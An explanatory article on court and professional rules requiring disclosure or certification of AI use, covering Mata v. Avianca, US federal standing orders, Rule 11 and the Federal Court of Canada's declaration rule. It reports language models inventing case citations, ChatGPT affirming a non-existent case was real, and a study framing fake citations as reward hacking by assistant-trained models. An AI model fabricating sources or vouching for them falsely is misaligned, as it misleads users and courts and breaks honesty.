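# Mandatory disclosure of AI assistance in professional work and what it achieves

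## What disclosure rules and certification rules ask of professionals

Mandatory disclosure rules require professionals to say when an AI system helped produce their work. Courts, scientific journals, regulators and government clients have introduced such rules since 2023, mostly with language models in mind, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some authorities require a statement that a person has checked the work, or that its content is correct, either instead of disclosure or in addition to it.

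*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), decided by Judge P. Kevin Castel in a Manhattan federal court, is an early example of the failure these rules address. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late. On 1 March 2023 Mata's lawyer, Peter LoDuca, filed a response that his colleague Steven Schwartz had researched with ChatGPT. Six of the court decisions it cited did not exist. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases, and the judge could not find them either. When the court ordered LoDuca to produce copies, he filed excerpts that also came from ChatGPT. The lawyers did not admit the truth until 25 May. Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm, and made them write to Mata and to every judge named as the author of an invented decision.

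A fabricated citation is a reference to a case, paper or quotation that does not exist. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such errors to two causes. Models cannot work out facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, if their training text barely contained them, and tests give points for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know". Asking for sources can make fabrication more likely. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested openly available models on 900 questions, a third of them on American case law. Requesting citations raised the fabrication rate 47.8 percentage points more in models trained to be assistants than in models without that training. Schwartz's requests to ChatGPT included "provide case law" and "show me more cases".

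### Four kinds of rule

A disclosure rule requires a person to state that AI helped prepare a piece of work. Under the *2024 Local Rules Amendments* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, a brief prepared using generative AI "must disclose this fact on the first page".

A certification of review is a signed statement that a person has checked AI-assisted work. Judge Brantley Starr of the same Texas court requires one. He was the first federal judge to issue a standing order (a general instruction for every case before that judge) on AI. Under the court's *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*, lawyers who do not rule out AI drafting promise that a human being will check the language for accuracy "using print reporters or traditional legal databases".

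A professional who signs an accuracy certificate vouches for the content, whatever tool produced it. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), anyone who signs a court filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited".

A non-use declaration is a statement that AI played no part, or did not shape the content. In October 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, recommended one for witnesses of fact. They would declare that no AI tool "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026).

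Rules often mix these types. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) noted that some judges' orders require disclosure, some certification, some both and some neither. A standing order in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia (2025) requires the filer to name the AI tool and certify, under penalty of perjury, an independent review for accuracy. The Texas disclosure rule includes an implicit declaration of non-use, since anyone who files a brief without an AI notice thereby certifies that no part of it came from generative AI.

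To see how the rules differ, suppose a lawyer has a language model draft a brief with 20 citations, and two of the cases do not exist.

| Rule | What she must do before filing | What she states | If she files the draft with the statement, having checked nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | Add a notice; the rule requires no work on the citations | AI helped prepare the brief | The statement is true and she has obeyed the rule |
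| Certification of review | Have a person look up all 20 cases | A person checked what the model drafted | The statement is false, and would be false even if all 20 cases were real |
| Accuracy certificate | Whatever satisfies her that the citations are right | All 20 cases exist and the brief cites them accurately | The statement is false, and would still be false if she had checked with care and missed one |
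| Non-use declaration | Discard the draft and write the brief without AI | AI played no part in the brief | The statement is false because of the draft, whatever the state of the citations |

If all 20 cases had been real, a lawyer who had looked up none of them could have signed the accuracy certificate and been right by luck.

Some of these statements are also easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone with access to a law library can test an accuracy certificate by looking up the cases the brief cites. But readers cannot tell from the brief alone who or what drafted it, or whether anybody opened the cases, so a false disclosure or a false certification of review is likely to come to light only when something else goes wrong. It can also be unclear what counts as review. *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (Berman, 2026) describes a federal ruling in North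 Carolina that running cite-checking software does not satisfy the court's standing order, which requires verification by a lawyer or supervised paralegal. An Oregon appeals court went further in a decision that Berman quotes, saying that generating briefs with AI and then merely checking the citations "bears no resemblance to the competent practice of law".

### Verification and accountability

Verification means checking the content of a work against sources independent of the tool that wrote it. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese", one of the cases it had produced, was real, and the answer was yes. This was not verification, because he was relying on the same tool. He had also searched for the full decision elsewhere, which did count as verification, but he did not act on his failure to find it.

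Accountability means that an identifiable person has to answer for an error and bear the consequences. It can exist in full without verification, and *Mata* is a clear example. LoDuca signed the March filing beneath a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that its contents were "true and correct", which was in effect an accuracy certificate. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs what lawyers present to federal courts, the filing already counted as his assurance that he had made a reasonable inquiry into the law. But he had read the document for style and grammar and had not opened any of the cases. Avianca's lawyers and the judge checked them, with no AI notice to prompt them.

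A court can also hold a lawyer to account without a disclosure. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina held a lawyer responsible for fabricated authorities "regardless of how they came to appear in the brief". In *Mata*, though, candour affected the degree of blame. Judge Castel saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, but he counted Schwartz's failure in April to disclose the reliance on ChatGPT towards a finding of bad faith. He also said the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had told the truth soon after Avianca's challenge.

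The threat of sanctions under Rule 11 is supposed to give lawyers an "incentive to stop, think and investigate more carefully", in the Supreme Court's words, which Castel quotes. But that incentive works only on someone who suspects there is something to find. Schwartz thought ChatGPT was a kind of super search engine and testified about one of the cases, "I just never thought it could be made up." A rule that named AI might have made him suspicious. This is probably the best argument for having such a rule on top of a general duty of care, though it weakens as the profession learns about the problem from other sources.

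### What the rules are for

Authorities adopt these rules for several purposes and seldom distinguish between them. The Illinois 19th Judicial Circuit Court's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Litigation* (2025) gives its aims as transparency, accountability and the fair administration of justice, which are broad enough to cover nearly any purpose.

One aim is to prompt authors to check their work. Starr's certificate does this directly by requiring a human to check AI-drafted text before it is filed. Another aim is to show readers where to check. An order from Judge Stephen Vaden of the US Court of International Trade requires lawyers to identify the AI program and every passage drafted with its help, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's comparison of the first federal orders of 2023. If six of a brief's 20 citations fall within the marked passages, an opponent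 short of time can check those six first. A bare notice on the first page doesn't show which passages to check, although the Texas rule lets the judge ask for the specific parts.

Rules may also make clear who is responsible. A lawyer who signs Starr's certificate accepts responsibility for the whole filing, whether or not AI drafted any of it, and so cannot use the AI as an excuse.

The remaining two aims have little to do with errors, so the declarations that serve them shouldn't be judged by whether they catch mistakes. Vaden's order also requires lawyers to certify that their use of the program has not disclosed confidential or business proprietary information to anyone unauthorised, since whatever a lawyer types into a chatbot may leave the lawyer's control. A lawyer could truthfully certify this about a brief full of fabricated citations. The Civil Justice Council wants its non-use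 declaration to ensure that witnesses give evidence "in their own words", as Legal Futures reports. A statement drafted by AI could be accurate in every line and still defeat that purpose. The Council proposes no AI declaration for written legal arguments, as long as they name a legal representative who takes professional responsibility for them.

### From declaration to verification

Where the aim is to catch errors, a disclosure rule works indirectly, since it does not require anybody to check anything. For it to improve verification, six things have to happen:

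1. The author knows the rule.
2. The author understands what counts as use of AI.
3. The author declares truthfully.
4. The reader sees the declaration.
5. The reader checks more than he or she would have done without it.
6. The extra checking catches errors, or the prospect of it deters them.

Each of the following cases tests one or more of these links. A chain of six links can be weak even when every link is fairly strong. For illustration, if each link holds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones have held, the whole chain holds about 53% of the time (0.9 to the sixth power). If each holds 80% of the time, the whole chain holds about 26% of the time. Disclosure rules can also work by a shorter route, when an author who knows that a notice must go on the first page checks the draft before anyone else sees it. That route needs the first two links and a belief that somebody will look.

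Knowing the rule is hard where requirements differ from one judge to the next, perhaps most of all for self-represented litigants, who have no lawyer. *Pro Se Plaintiffs' Failure To Comply With AI Certifications Nets Different Results* (Mealey's, 2025) describes two such litigants, in federal courts in Georgia and North Carolina, who left out the AI certificates that the courts required. One court struck out the litigant's motion. The other said that disclosure is meant to protect the court, not to serve as a tool for striking filings.

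It is hard to define what counts as using AI. The UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) points out that legal databases such as Westlaw and Lexis have used AI to order their search results for decades. Lawyers subject to a rule about any "use of AI" may therefore be using it without knowing it, or without knowing whether to disclose it. The Illinois 19th Judicial Circuit Court defines AI as any technology that simulates human intelligence, including systems that generate recommendations or predictions. Read literally, this definition covers much ordinary office software. The Northern District of Texas limits its rule to tools that can generate new content in response to a prompt, and the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), the interim report that preceded its October recommendations, exempted transcription and spell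 checking. A broad definition risks putting a notice on every brief, which would give readers no reason to look harder at any particular one.

Disclosing AI use works against the author's interest if a notice invites suspicion and nondisclosure usually goes undetected. Courts can punish nondisclosure when they find it. In *Wilson v. Kipp Texas* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas found that a lawyer had used generative AI without the required notice. Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025) stressed that the resulting sanction was not for fake citations. This one case does not show how many briefs with undeclared AI use go unnoticed.

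Drafters of rules can influence whether the reader sees the declaration, and the Texas court sensibly chose to put it on the first page, under a set heading. They have much less control over what the reader does next. Avianca's lawyers had every reason to look up the cases their opponent cited and needed no notice to do so. A journal's reviewer or a government client has no opponent to do that checking, so a notice could matter more there. It could also lead readers to check less, if they take an author's openness as a sign of care.

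Even a reader who does check may look for the wrong thing. Avianca's lawyers complained that they could not find most of the cases cited in the March filing, and that the few they did find "do not stand for the propositions for which they are cited". A search by case name shows in minutes that a case can't be found, but somebody has to read the case to learn whether it supports the point it is cited for.

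## Standing orders of United States federal judges

Judge Starr issued his certificate requirement on 30 May 2023, three days after *The New York Times* reported on *Mata*. Everyone who appears before him, with or without a lawyer, must file the certificate once, on entering the case, and he strikes the filings of anyone who does not. Three more federal judges issued orders within ten days. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023) reproduces the main passages of all four. Judge Michael Baylson of the Eastern District of Pennsylvania required filers to disclose AI use and certify that somebody had verified every citation. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes of the Northern District of Illinois required them to name the tool and say how they had used it. Judge Vaden issued his order on marked passages and confidential information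 the same day.

After that the practice spread slowly. By February 2024, about 2% of the more than 1,600 federal district and magistrate judges had issued a total of 23 orders, according to Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*. Most of the orders allowed AI-generated content if the filer disclosed it and certified its accuracy. *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* (Martinson, 2025) reported that only a handful of judges issued orders or guidelines in the first half of 2025. Judge Nancy Rosenstengel of the Southern District of Illinois issued one as recently as November 2026.

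Later counts are larger but harder to interpret. Ropes & Gray's online tracker, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, has 145 entries under "Requires Disclosure and/or Verification", 357 that suggest caution and 5 that prohibit AI. These entries can't be read as a count of federal judges, because the tracker includes state courts and combines standing orders with local rules and decisions in single cases. One entry may also cover many judges, since a local rule binds a whole court. The figures go out of date quickly too. The version cited here has 688 entries on AI in filings or drafting, while another has 874.

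### What brings an order into play

The table compares seven texts. Michelle Yeary's survey of AI orders for the Drug and Device Law Blog describes the two that bind whole courts, in the Northern District of Texas and the Western District of North Carolina.

| Rule | Which tools | Which work | What the filer must state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Starr | Generative AI | Drafting | That it will draft nothing, or that a person will check what it drafts |
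| Judge Baylson | AI of any kind | Use "in any way" | The use of AI; that somebody has verified every citation |
| Magistrate Judge Fuentes (since withdrawn) | Generative AI | Research or drafting | The tool and how the filer used it |
| Judge Vaden | Generative AI working from natural-language prompts | Drafting | The program and the passages; that no confidential business information reached unauthorised parties |
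| Northern District of Texas | Generative AI | "Prepared", which may cover both | The use of AI, on the first page; the specific parts if the judge asks |
| Magistrate Judge Arteaga, Pennsylvania | Generative AI | Portions that AI generated | The use of AI, the portions and the tool; that the filer has verified the citations |
| Western District of North Carolina | AI of any kind, except AI built into traditional legal research tools | Research | That there was no such use; that a lawyer or paralegal has checked every statement and citation |

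Suppose a lawyer asks ChatGPT for cases, copies the citations into her brief and writes the argument herself. She can arguably tell Judge Starr that generative AI drafted no part of the filing, and she may not have to notify Judge Vaden. Baylson's order would require her to disclose, as Fuentes's did, and she could not sign the North Carolina certificate, which declares that AI was not used for research. Her colleague finds and reads his cases in a law library, then has ChatGPT write the argument. He must disclose this to Vaden but can sign the North Carolina certificate. She is much more likely than he is to file a fabricated citation, yet orders that cover only drafting may miss her. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) makes the same criticism of an Illinois federal judge's ban on using AI to "draft memoranda".

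North Carolina's exemption for legal research tools also looks generous now. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a preregistered evaluation in which commercial legal research tools, some of them marketed as free of hallucinations, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. It also mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote the filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. A lawyer who did that in North Carolina could truthfully declare non-use, but would be falsely certifying that a lawyer or paralegal had checked every citation.

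The orders require very different amounts of information. A Texas notice may consist of one sentence, whereas disclosure under Arteaga's order, dated 15 May 2025, lets an opponent see which passages came from which tool. Under Vaden's order, any party may respond to the notice with a motion for whatever relief the disclosed facts warrant. Judge Cronan in the Southern District of New York goes further on verification, requiring litigants to describe in detail how they checked the AI tool's output. A lawyer who checked nothing would have to invent those steps, which is probably harder to do without thinking than signing a standard sentence.

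Some orders bind only certain people. *Standing Orders* (Brown, Walters and colleagues, 2024) found that several judges addressed only lawyers appearing *pro hac vice* (admitted for a single case in a court where they do not normally practise). The Eastern District of Missouri banned generative AI only for self-represented litigants.

### What a signature already certifies

Rule 11 attached consequences to a signature long before language models existed. A lawyer must sign every pleading, motion and other paper in a civil case, and people without a lawyer must sign their own. The court strikes an unsigned paper unless the filer signs it promptly after being told the signature is missing.

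By signing or filing the paper, or by relying on it later in argument, the person certifies four things:

1. The paper serves no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
2. Existing law supports its legal contentions, or there is a serious argument for changing the law.
3. Evidence supports its factual contentions, or probably will after further investigation.
4. Its denials of the other side's facts rest on the evidence or on reasonable belief.

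The signer vouches for all this to the best of his or her "knowledge, information, and belief, formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so the rule does not require anyone to guarantee that the law in a brief is right. The lawyer with 20 citations would have a good defence if she had carefully looked up every one and missed a single error, but an honest belief that they were real would not protect her if she had looked up none. Rule 11 is therefore closer to a certification of review than to a certificate of accuracy, although it does not mention AI or specify what checking is enough.

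Fabricated cases usually fall under the second item. Judge Castel wrote in *Mata* that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). In July 2025, a Colorado federal court applied the standard to two lawyers for Mike Lindell, the head of the bedding company MyPillow. Their brief contained fabricated cases, false quotations and misdescribed decisions. According to researcher Damien Charlotin's database of such rulings, the court held that the lawyers "were not reasonable in certifying" their legal contentions and fined each of them $3,000.

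An opponent who wants sanctions must first serve the motion on the filer, who then has 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. A judge can also act without a motion by ordering the filer to explain why the court should not impose a penalty. The court may sanction the lawyer, the law firm or the party responsible, and the penalty must not exceed what is needed to deter repetition. Rule 26(g) requires a similar certification for the requests and responses that parties use to exchange evidence, which Rule 11 does not cover.

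### Do the orders add anything?

Grossman and colleagues, one of whom is a retired federal judge, concluded in 2023 that the orders were redundant. A lawyer who relies on AI citations without checking them has already failed to make a reasonable inquiry, and they found it hard to imagine how a judge's own order would add deterrence. They also objected that lawyers have to look for an order in every case, guess whether a grammar checker counts as AI, and perhaps reveal something of how they prepared the case. They added that people who can't afford a lawyer might give up a tool that would have helped them. If a court felt the need to act, they preferred a local rule for the whole court, adopted after public comment.

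This argument is largely right about lawyers' duty to check, but the orders go beyond that duty. Vaden requires lawyers to mark AI-drafted passages, which Rule 11 does not. The wording also differs slightly, since Rule 11 refers to contentions and Baylson's order to "each and every citation". A contention can be sound even if one of the five cases cited for it is invented. Courts have used Rule 11 to punish citations of invented cases anyway, so the difference may matter little in practice.

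Defenders of the orders can reply that the orders give notice to self-represented litigants. Hicks notes that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve such litigants. Rule 11 binds them too, but few are likely to have read it. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) cites rulings in which courts found that self-represented litigants often do not know that AI can invent cases. They could learn this from Starr's certificate, which they must file to proceed, but an order posted among a judge's procedures on a court website is hardly easier to find than Rule 11. Liu and colleagues consider that courts' responses so far, including mandatory disclosure, were neither designed for these litigants nor directed at them.

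Knowing that citations should be checked is also of little use to litigants who lack the means to check them. The main commercial legal databases charge for access, and CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions, has gaps. When Liu and colleagues built a test set from real briefs, 132 of the correct citations returned no result there. A litigant could search for a real case, find nothing and conclude that it was fake.

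A certificate can also work as a reminder. Lawyers file Starr's at the start of a case, perhaps months before the brief that contains the error. Judge Berger's standing order in the Middle District of Florida puts the certificate at the end of every filing. It covers text drafted by AI "even if later edited by a human", and the filer certifies both that the cited cases exist and that the filing accurately reflects their contents. This is more likely to prompt a tired lawyer to check the brief than a certificate she signed months earlier, though she may come to paste it in without reading it.

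Another argument for the orders is that they make sanctions easier. Under Rule 11 alone, a court has to decide what inquiry was reasonable, but with a certificate it can compare a specific statement with what the filer did. Yeary advises litigators to read their opponents' certifications closely because the orders "tee up Rule 11 motions". The argument works well for orders that require filers to certify review, but less well for those that require only disclosure of AI use, because the court must first establish that the filer used AI.

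*Hill v. Oklahoma*, decided in the Western District of Oklahoma in July 2025, shows the difficulty of enforcing a disclosure rule. The judge's chambers rules required filers to disclose any use of generative AI, name the tool and certify that they had checked its output. Hill's lawyer filed a response with a fabricated case, a false quotation and a misdescribed decision, and included no disclosure or certification. According to Charlotin's entry, the court said that the errors suggested AI, "or otherwise counsel produced exceptionally sloppy work". Under the rules, nondisclosure could bring sanctions, but the lawyer received only a warning. A disclosure rule is meant to alert the court to AI use before it finds errors, but here the errors led the court to suspect AI. In *Wilson v. Kipp Texas*, by contrast, the court found undeclared AI use and could impose a sanction for that alone.

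Mild outcomes are common with or without an order. Langham (2026), using Charlotin's data, counted 524 US cases in 2025, of which 97 (fewer than one in five) ended in a monetary sanction and 59 in a disciplinary referral. Many of those cases involved people without lawyers, whom judges tend to treat leniently, and the figures do not separate courts with AI orders from those without.

### The Fifth Circuit and Judge Fuentes

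The argument that these rules are redundant succeeded most clearly in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In November 2023 the court proposed that lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI in drafting or that a human had reviewed everything the AI wrote, including citations and legal analysis. Brown and colleagues noted that a "material misrepresentation" could have led the court to strike the document or impose sanctions. Lawyers had until 4 January 2024 to comment, and many wrote that the rule was unnecessary because they already answered for the accuracy of their filings. The court announced in June 2024 that it would not adopt the rule, a decision the UNC Law Library attributes to those comments. Other lawyers thought the proposal too weak, according to the news digest in Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial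 Intelligence*.

Fuentes withdrew his order at about the same time, almost a year after issuing it. He told a panel at the American Bar Association's annual meeting that it had become unnecessary and was slightly burdensome, Law360 reported. Lawyers before him no longer had to name the AI tool they used, but their obligations otherwise changed little. The order had said that he would continue to treat a signature under Rule 11 as a representation that "living, breathing, thinking human beings" had read every authority cited.

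In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that fabricated citations had become an even greater problem, one that "shows no sign of abating". *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* (Coale, 2026) reports that the court fined the lawyer $2,500 for a reply brief with several invented citations and for evasive answers to the court about them. The commenters of 2024 could fairly point out that the court needed no AI rule to hold her accountable. *Fletcher* does not show whether a certificate would have made her open the cases before filing.

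### What Charlotin's database can show

Nearly everyone who argues about the orders cites Charlotin's totals. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives 2,334 cases worldwide as of 23 November 2026. The latest separate figure for the United States is from 12 October, when the software vendor Vaquill AI (2026) found that 1,492 of 2,184 cases (68%) were US cases.

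Charlotin counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on content invented by AI. He excludes mere allegations, with some exceptions. His list omits fabricated citations that nobody noticed and those that an opponent noticed but no judge discussed. Federal standing orders could have influenced only some of the listed cases, since the list includes state courts and foreign tribunals. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counted more than 220 cases on federal dockets in the first quarter of 2026, when Charlotin logged 462 worldwide.

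Langham's figures for the United States rose from 11 cases in 2023 to 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 by late July. The *National Law Review* article, published in June 2026, infers from similar totals that "disclosure requirements of all kinds are not working". It proposes that filers attach a copy of every case they cite, so that the filing system can reject a citation without one. That may be a good idea, but the totals do not show that disclosure requirements are failing.

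A running total can only go up, so its rise doesn't show that the orders fail. The number of new cases has been falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter, though decisions that Charlotin finds late may raise that figure. The fall doesn't show that the orders work either, and Charlotin attributes it mostly to better models and tools.

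Use of AI has also grown enormously, and the database does not record how many briefs lawyers and litigants prepare with it. Suppose that people file 1,000 AI-assisted briefs in a year and 20 of them, or 2%, contain a fabricated case. If use then grows tenfold while a new order halves the error rate to 1%, the number of bad briefs rises fivefold to 100, even though the order has worked very well.

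The number of fabricated citations can also rise or fall by a large factor as the models change, even if the rules and lawyers' habits stay the same. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up the more than 8,000 citations they produced. Early models invented or mismatched about 25% of them, the best version from mid-2024 only 1.23%, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, 6.57%. Newer models also put more citations into each document and drew on less familiar cases. These results do not contradict Charlotin's explanation for the decline in 2026, since the experiment ended with models from 2025.

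Detection has also changed, as judges and opponents now know what an invented case looks like, and Charlotin supplements referrals with targeted searches and automated extraction. An order could increase the count in its own court by prompting the judge to look harder. Better tools may also be removing the errors that are easiest to find. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an AI agent running on GPT-5 caught most non-existent cases but only 52.8% of wrong page references. If invented cases are replaced by real ones cited for points they do not support, the count may fall faster than the number of errors.

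No published study appears to have compared courts that have standing orders on AI with courts that do not. A simple comparison would not be enough, because judges who have already encountered fabricated citations may be the most likely to issue an order. But federal district courts commonly assign cases to their judges at random, and judges in the same courthouse have adopted orders at different times or not at all. Researchers could therefore measure how the rate of fabricated citations in briefs changed after a judge issued an order, and compare that with the change over the same months in briefs filed with colleagues who had no order. They would have to check the citations in a random sample of those briefs themselves, because court decisions record only the fabrications that somebody caught.

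## The Federal Court of Canada's AI declaration

The debate over the American orders has included almost no figures on how many filers obey them, but judges of the Federal Court of Canada have given rough figures for their own rule. The court is a national trial court that spends much of its time reviewing the government's immigration decisions. Since 20 December 2023, it has expected everyone who appears before it to declare AI-generated content.

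The first notice applied to anyone who had used AI "to create or generate new content" in a document for the court, according to Law360 Canada's *Federal Court mandates AI usage disclosure*. The Canadian Bar Association had asked for a wider and longer consultation. Intellectual property lawyers had also resisted a requirement for senior counsel to sign off, according to the association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025), and the notice did not include one.

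### What filers must declare

Chief Justice Paul Crampton issued a fuller version on 7 May 2024. The Federal Court's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024) requires a declaration in the first paragraph of any document with content that AI directly created. The declaration covers either the whole document or specific paragraphs, and the court's sample is one sentence that identifies paragraphs 20 to 30.

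Filers must declare AI use if its role "resembles that of a co-author". They need not declare AI that only criticised human writing or suggested changes to it, if a person considered the changes and made them by hand. The notice also exempts software that cannot generate new content, such as voice recognition. It does not apply to tribunal records sent to the court, or to expert reports, whose authors should disclose AI use under a separate code. A lawyer who takes over a case must make "best efforts" to find out whether AI wrote any earlier documents.

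The rule requires only disclosure, although the court also "urges" filers to verify AI content and reminds them that whoever signs a document is responsible for its accuracy. The court promised that a declaration "in and of itself, will not attract an adverse inference", meaning that judges will not hold the declaration by itself against the filer. The rule applies to both lawyers and self-represented litigants because the court thought it unfair to impose special AI duties only on people without lawyers.

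Justice Alan Diner, who then chaired the court's technology committee, explained the test in a YouTube video described in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024). Filers should ask whether AI is doing something they would once have done themselves or given to a junior colleague. They must declare text they paste from a chatbot, including selected parts of its assessment of an opponent's argument. They must also declare AI translations, but they don't have to declare the use of a grammar checker.

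In Diner's most demanding example, a filer asks an AI for the leading cases on an issue. The filer must declare this even if a person has since confirmed that every case is real. Diner reasoned that checking is the human's job anyway, and the AI still generated the content. So the lawyer in the previous section who gets her cases from ChatGPT and writes the argument herself must declare this in Canada, though some of the American orders would not cover her.

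But her declaration would be the same whether she had read all 20 cases or none, so it would not help a busy opponent decide how carefully to check them. If careful lawyers are more likely both to check their citations and to obey court notices, filings with a declaration could even be safer than those without one. In Diner's favour, an opponent may still want to read a case because a lawyer who confirmed that it exists may not have checked that it supports her point.

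### How many people declare

By early November 2024 the court had received two declarations, one in English and one in French. Crampton later said that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 had disclosed AI use, according to National Magazine's *'If you're going to be using AI, we want to know'*. Minutes of a May 2025 meeting between judges and lawyers put the number at "only 4–5 at last check", apparently counting from the start of the rule. In October 2025 Crampton was still complaining that very few lawyers declared AI use. The court does not appear to have released a figure for 2026.

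Four declarations in 28,000 filings is one in 7,000. Most filers may not have used AI, so the compliance rate depends on how many did. If one filing in ten contained AI content, 2,800 filings needed a declaration and about one in 700 of them had it. If one filing in a hundred did, the rate was one in 70. For the rate to reach 50%, only eight filings in the whole year could have contained AI content.

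The 28,000 "filings" seem to be cases rather than documents. The court expected about 24,000 immigration cases alone that year, and its electronic system handled 15,385 submissions in October, according to the Canadian Bar Association's *Meeting of Federal Court with CBA*. The share of documents with a declaration would therefore be even lower, although many submissions are forms or evidence that nobody would draft with AI.

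### Why so few

Crampton suggested three explanations: people were not using AI to draft their submissions, did not know about the rule, or were deliberately ignoring it. He doubted the first because at conferences more than half the people in the room raised their hands when asked who used AI. That is weak evidence about court documents. Nalini Reddy, who represented immigration lawyers at a meeting with the judges in late 2024, was confident that most of those who raised their hands at one conference meant work outside litigation, such as letters supporting visa applications. Her point lowers the likely number of people using AI for court documents, but that number is still unlikely to be as low as eight.

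Some litigants may not know about the rule, especially those who represent themselves. Some lawyers may not know about it either. In *Hussein v Canada*, discussed below, a lawyer who had to explain his undeclared use of AI did not mention the notice.

Filers also had reason to be confused. In May 2025 the representative of the intellectual property lawyers was still asking when the rule required a declaration. Some months earlier, Crampton had admitted that its application to translation was uncertain. Diner said the rule did not cover legal research software, but that exclusion is hard to apply now that much of the software includes generative AI. This confusion could explain why a lawyer failed to declare a list of cases suggested by AI, but not why a lawyer failed to declare whole paragraphs pasted from it.

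The promise of no adverse inference binds only the court. Crampton wanted the declaration to make opponents examine each citation "with much greater care", so a filer who declares AI use invites scrutiny from the people most eager to find a mistake. Clients may also ask what they are paying for. Experiments in other settings have found that people who admit to using AI are trusted less. Scientific journals have also had low declaration rates from authors.

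Some filers may see nothing to gain from a declaration, since it brings no reward and nobody is likely to discover that AI supplied the citations if they are all correct. The available figures do not distinguish this motive from the others. The total rose only from two to four or five in the six months after the court posted its videos, which suggests that ignorance was not the only obstacle. However, many filers may never have seen the videos, as the English one had just over 400 views three days after it was posted.

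### From videos to threats

The court posted its videos on 1 November 2024, with Justice Sébastien Grammond explaining the rule in French. Its practice guidelines of 20 June 2025 warned that people who ignored the notice might have to pay costs or show why the court should not hold them in contempt, according to the law firm Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*. Four days later, an associate judge ordered a lawyer to pay costs personally over undeclared AI use, the court's first such order.

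Crampton called that order "a signal" (Schmitz, 2025, *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*). He said the court would not hesitate to order larger sums or begin contempt proceedings, because it could not have people "thumbing their noses at our practice directions". Crampton retired in autumn 2025, and Diner was Chief Justice by August 2026. The court has kept the 2024 notice.

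### What happened to filers who said nothing

In *Hussein v Canada* (2025 FC 1060), an immigration case, a lawyer filed a motion citing some authorities that the court could not find. The court asked for copies. Only after four directions from the court did he admit that he had relied on Visto.ai, an AI research tool for Canadian immigration lawyers, and had checked nothing. *Verify and Disclose AI Use* (2025), by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, explains that the tool had invented two cases and misstated the legal test for admitting new evidence, citing an irrelevant case in support. The lawyer had at first described the invented cases as "mis-cited", which Associate Judge Catharine Moore regarded as an attempt to mislead the court.

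In the Federal Court's costs ruling of June 2025, the judge wrote that the real issue was not the use of AI but "the failure to declare that use". But she ordered the lawyer to pay only $100 (all sums here are in Canadian dollars). He had apologised and had not charged his client. She also blamed the immigration minister's lawyers, who had not told the court about the fake cases or responded to any of its four directions.

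Diner had hoped that opposing lawyers would do most of the checking. They did so in *Mata* without a notice, but here the court had to do it. A declaration in the first paragraph might have prompted the minister's lawyers to look up the cases. That is probably the best argument for the rule in a court with so many immigration files. Still, lawyers who did not respond to four directions from the court might also have ignored the declaration requirement.

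The Canada Industrial Relations Board, a labour tribunal, had already told Munchang Choi, a self-represented litigant, about the notice in a 2024 decision, after he filed a submission with more than 30 false legal references. In *Lloyd's Register Canada v Choi* (2025 FC 1233), his opponent asked the Federal Court to remove a set of motion documents as abusive, and an associate judge ordered him to produce one of the cases he had cited, which did not exist. Choi admitted using AI for drafting and preliminary research but said he had written the citation incorrectly and had meant a different case. That case was about residential schools and had nothing to do with his point about summoning witnesses. In July 2025, Justice Simon Fothergill rejected the explanation, removed the documents and awarded the opponent $500. He treated the missing declaration and the invented case together as a serious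 matter, so the order does not show what penalty either would have brought alone.

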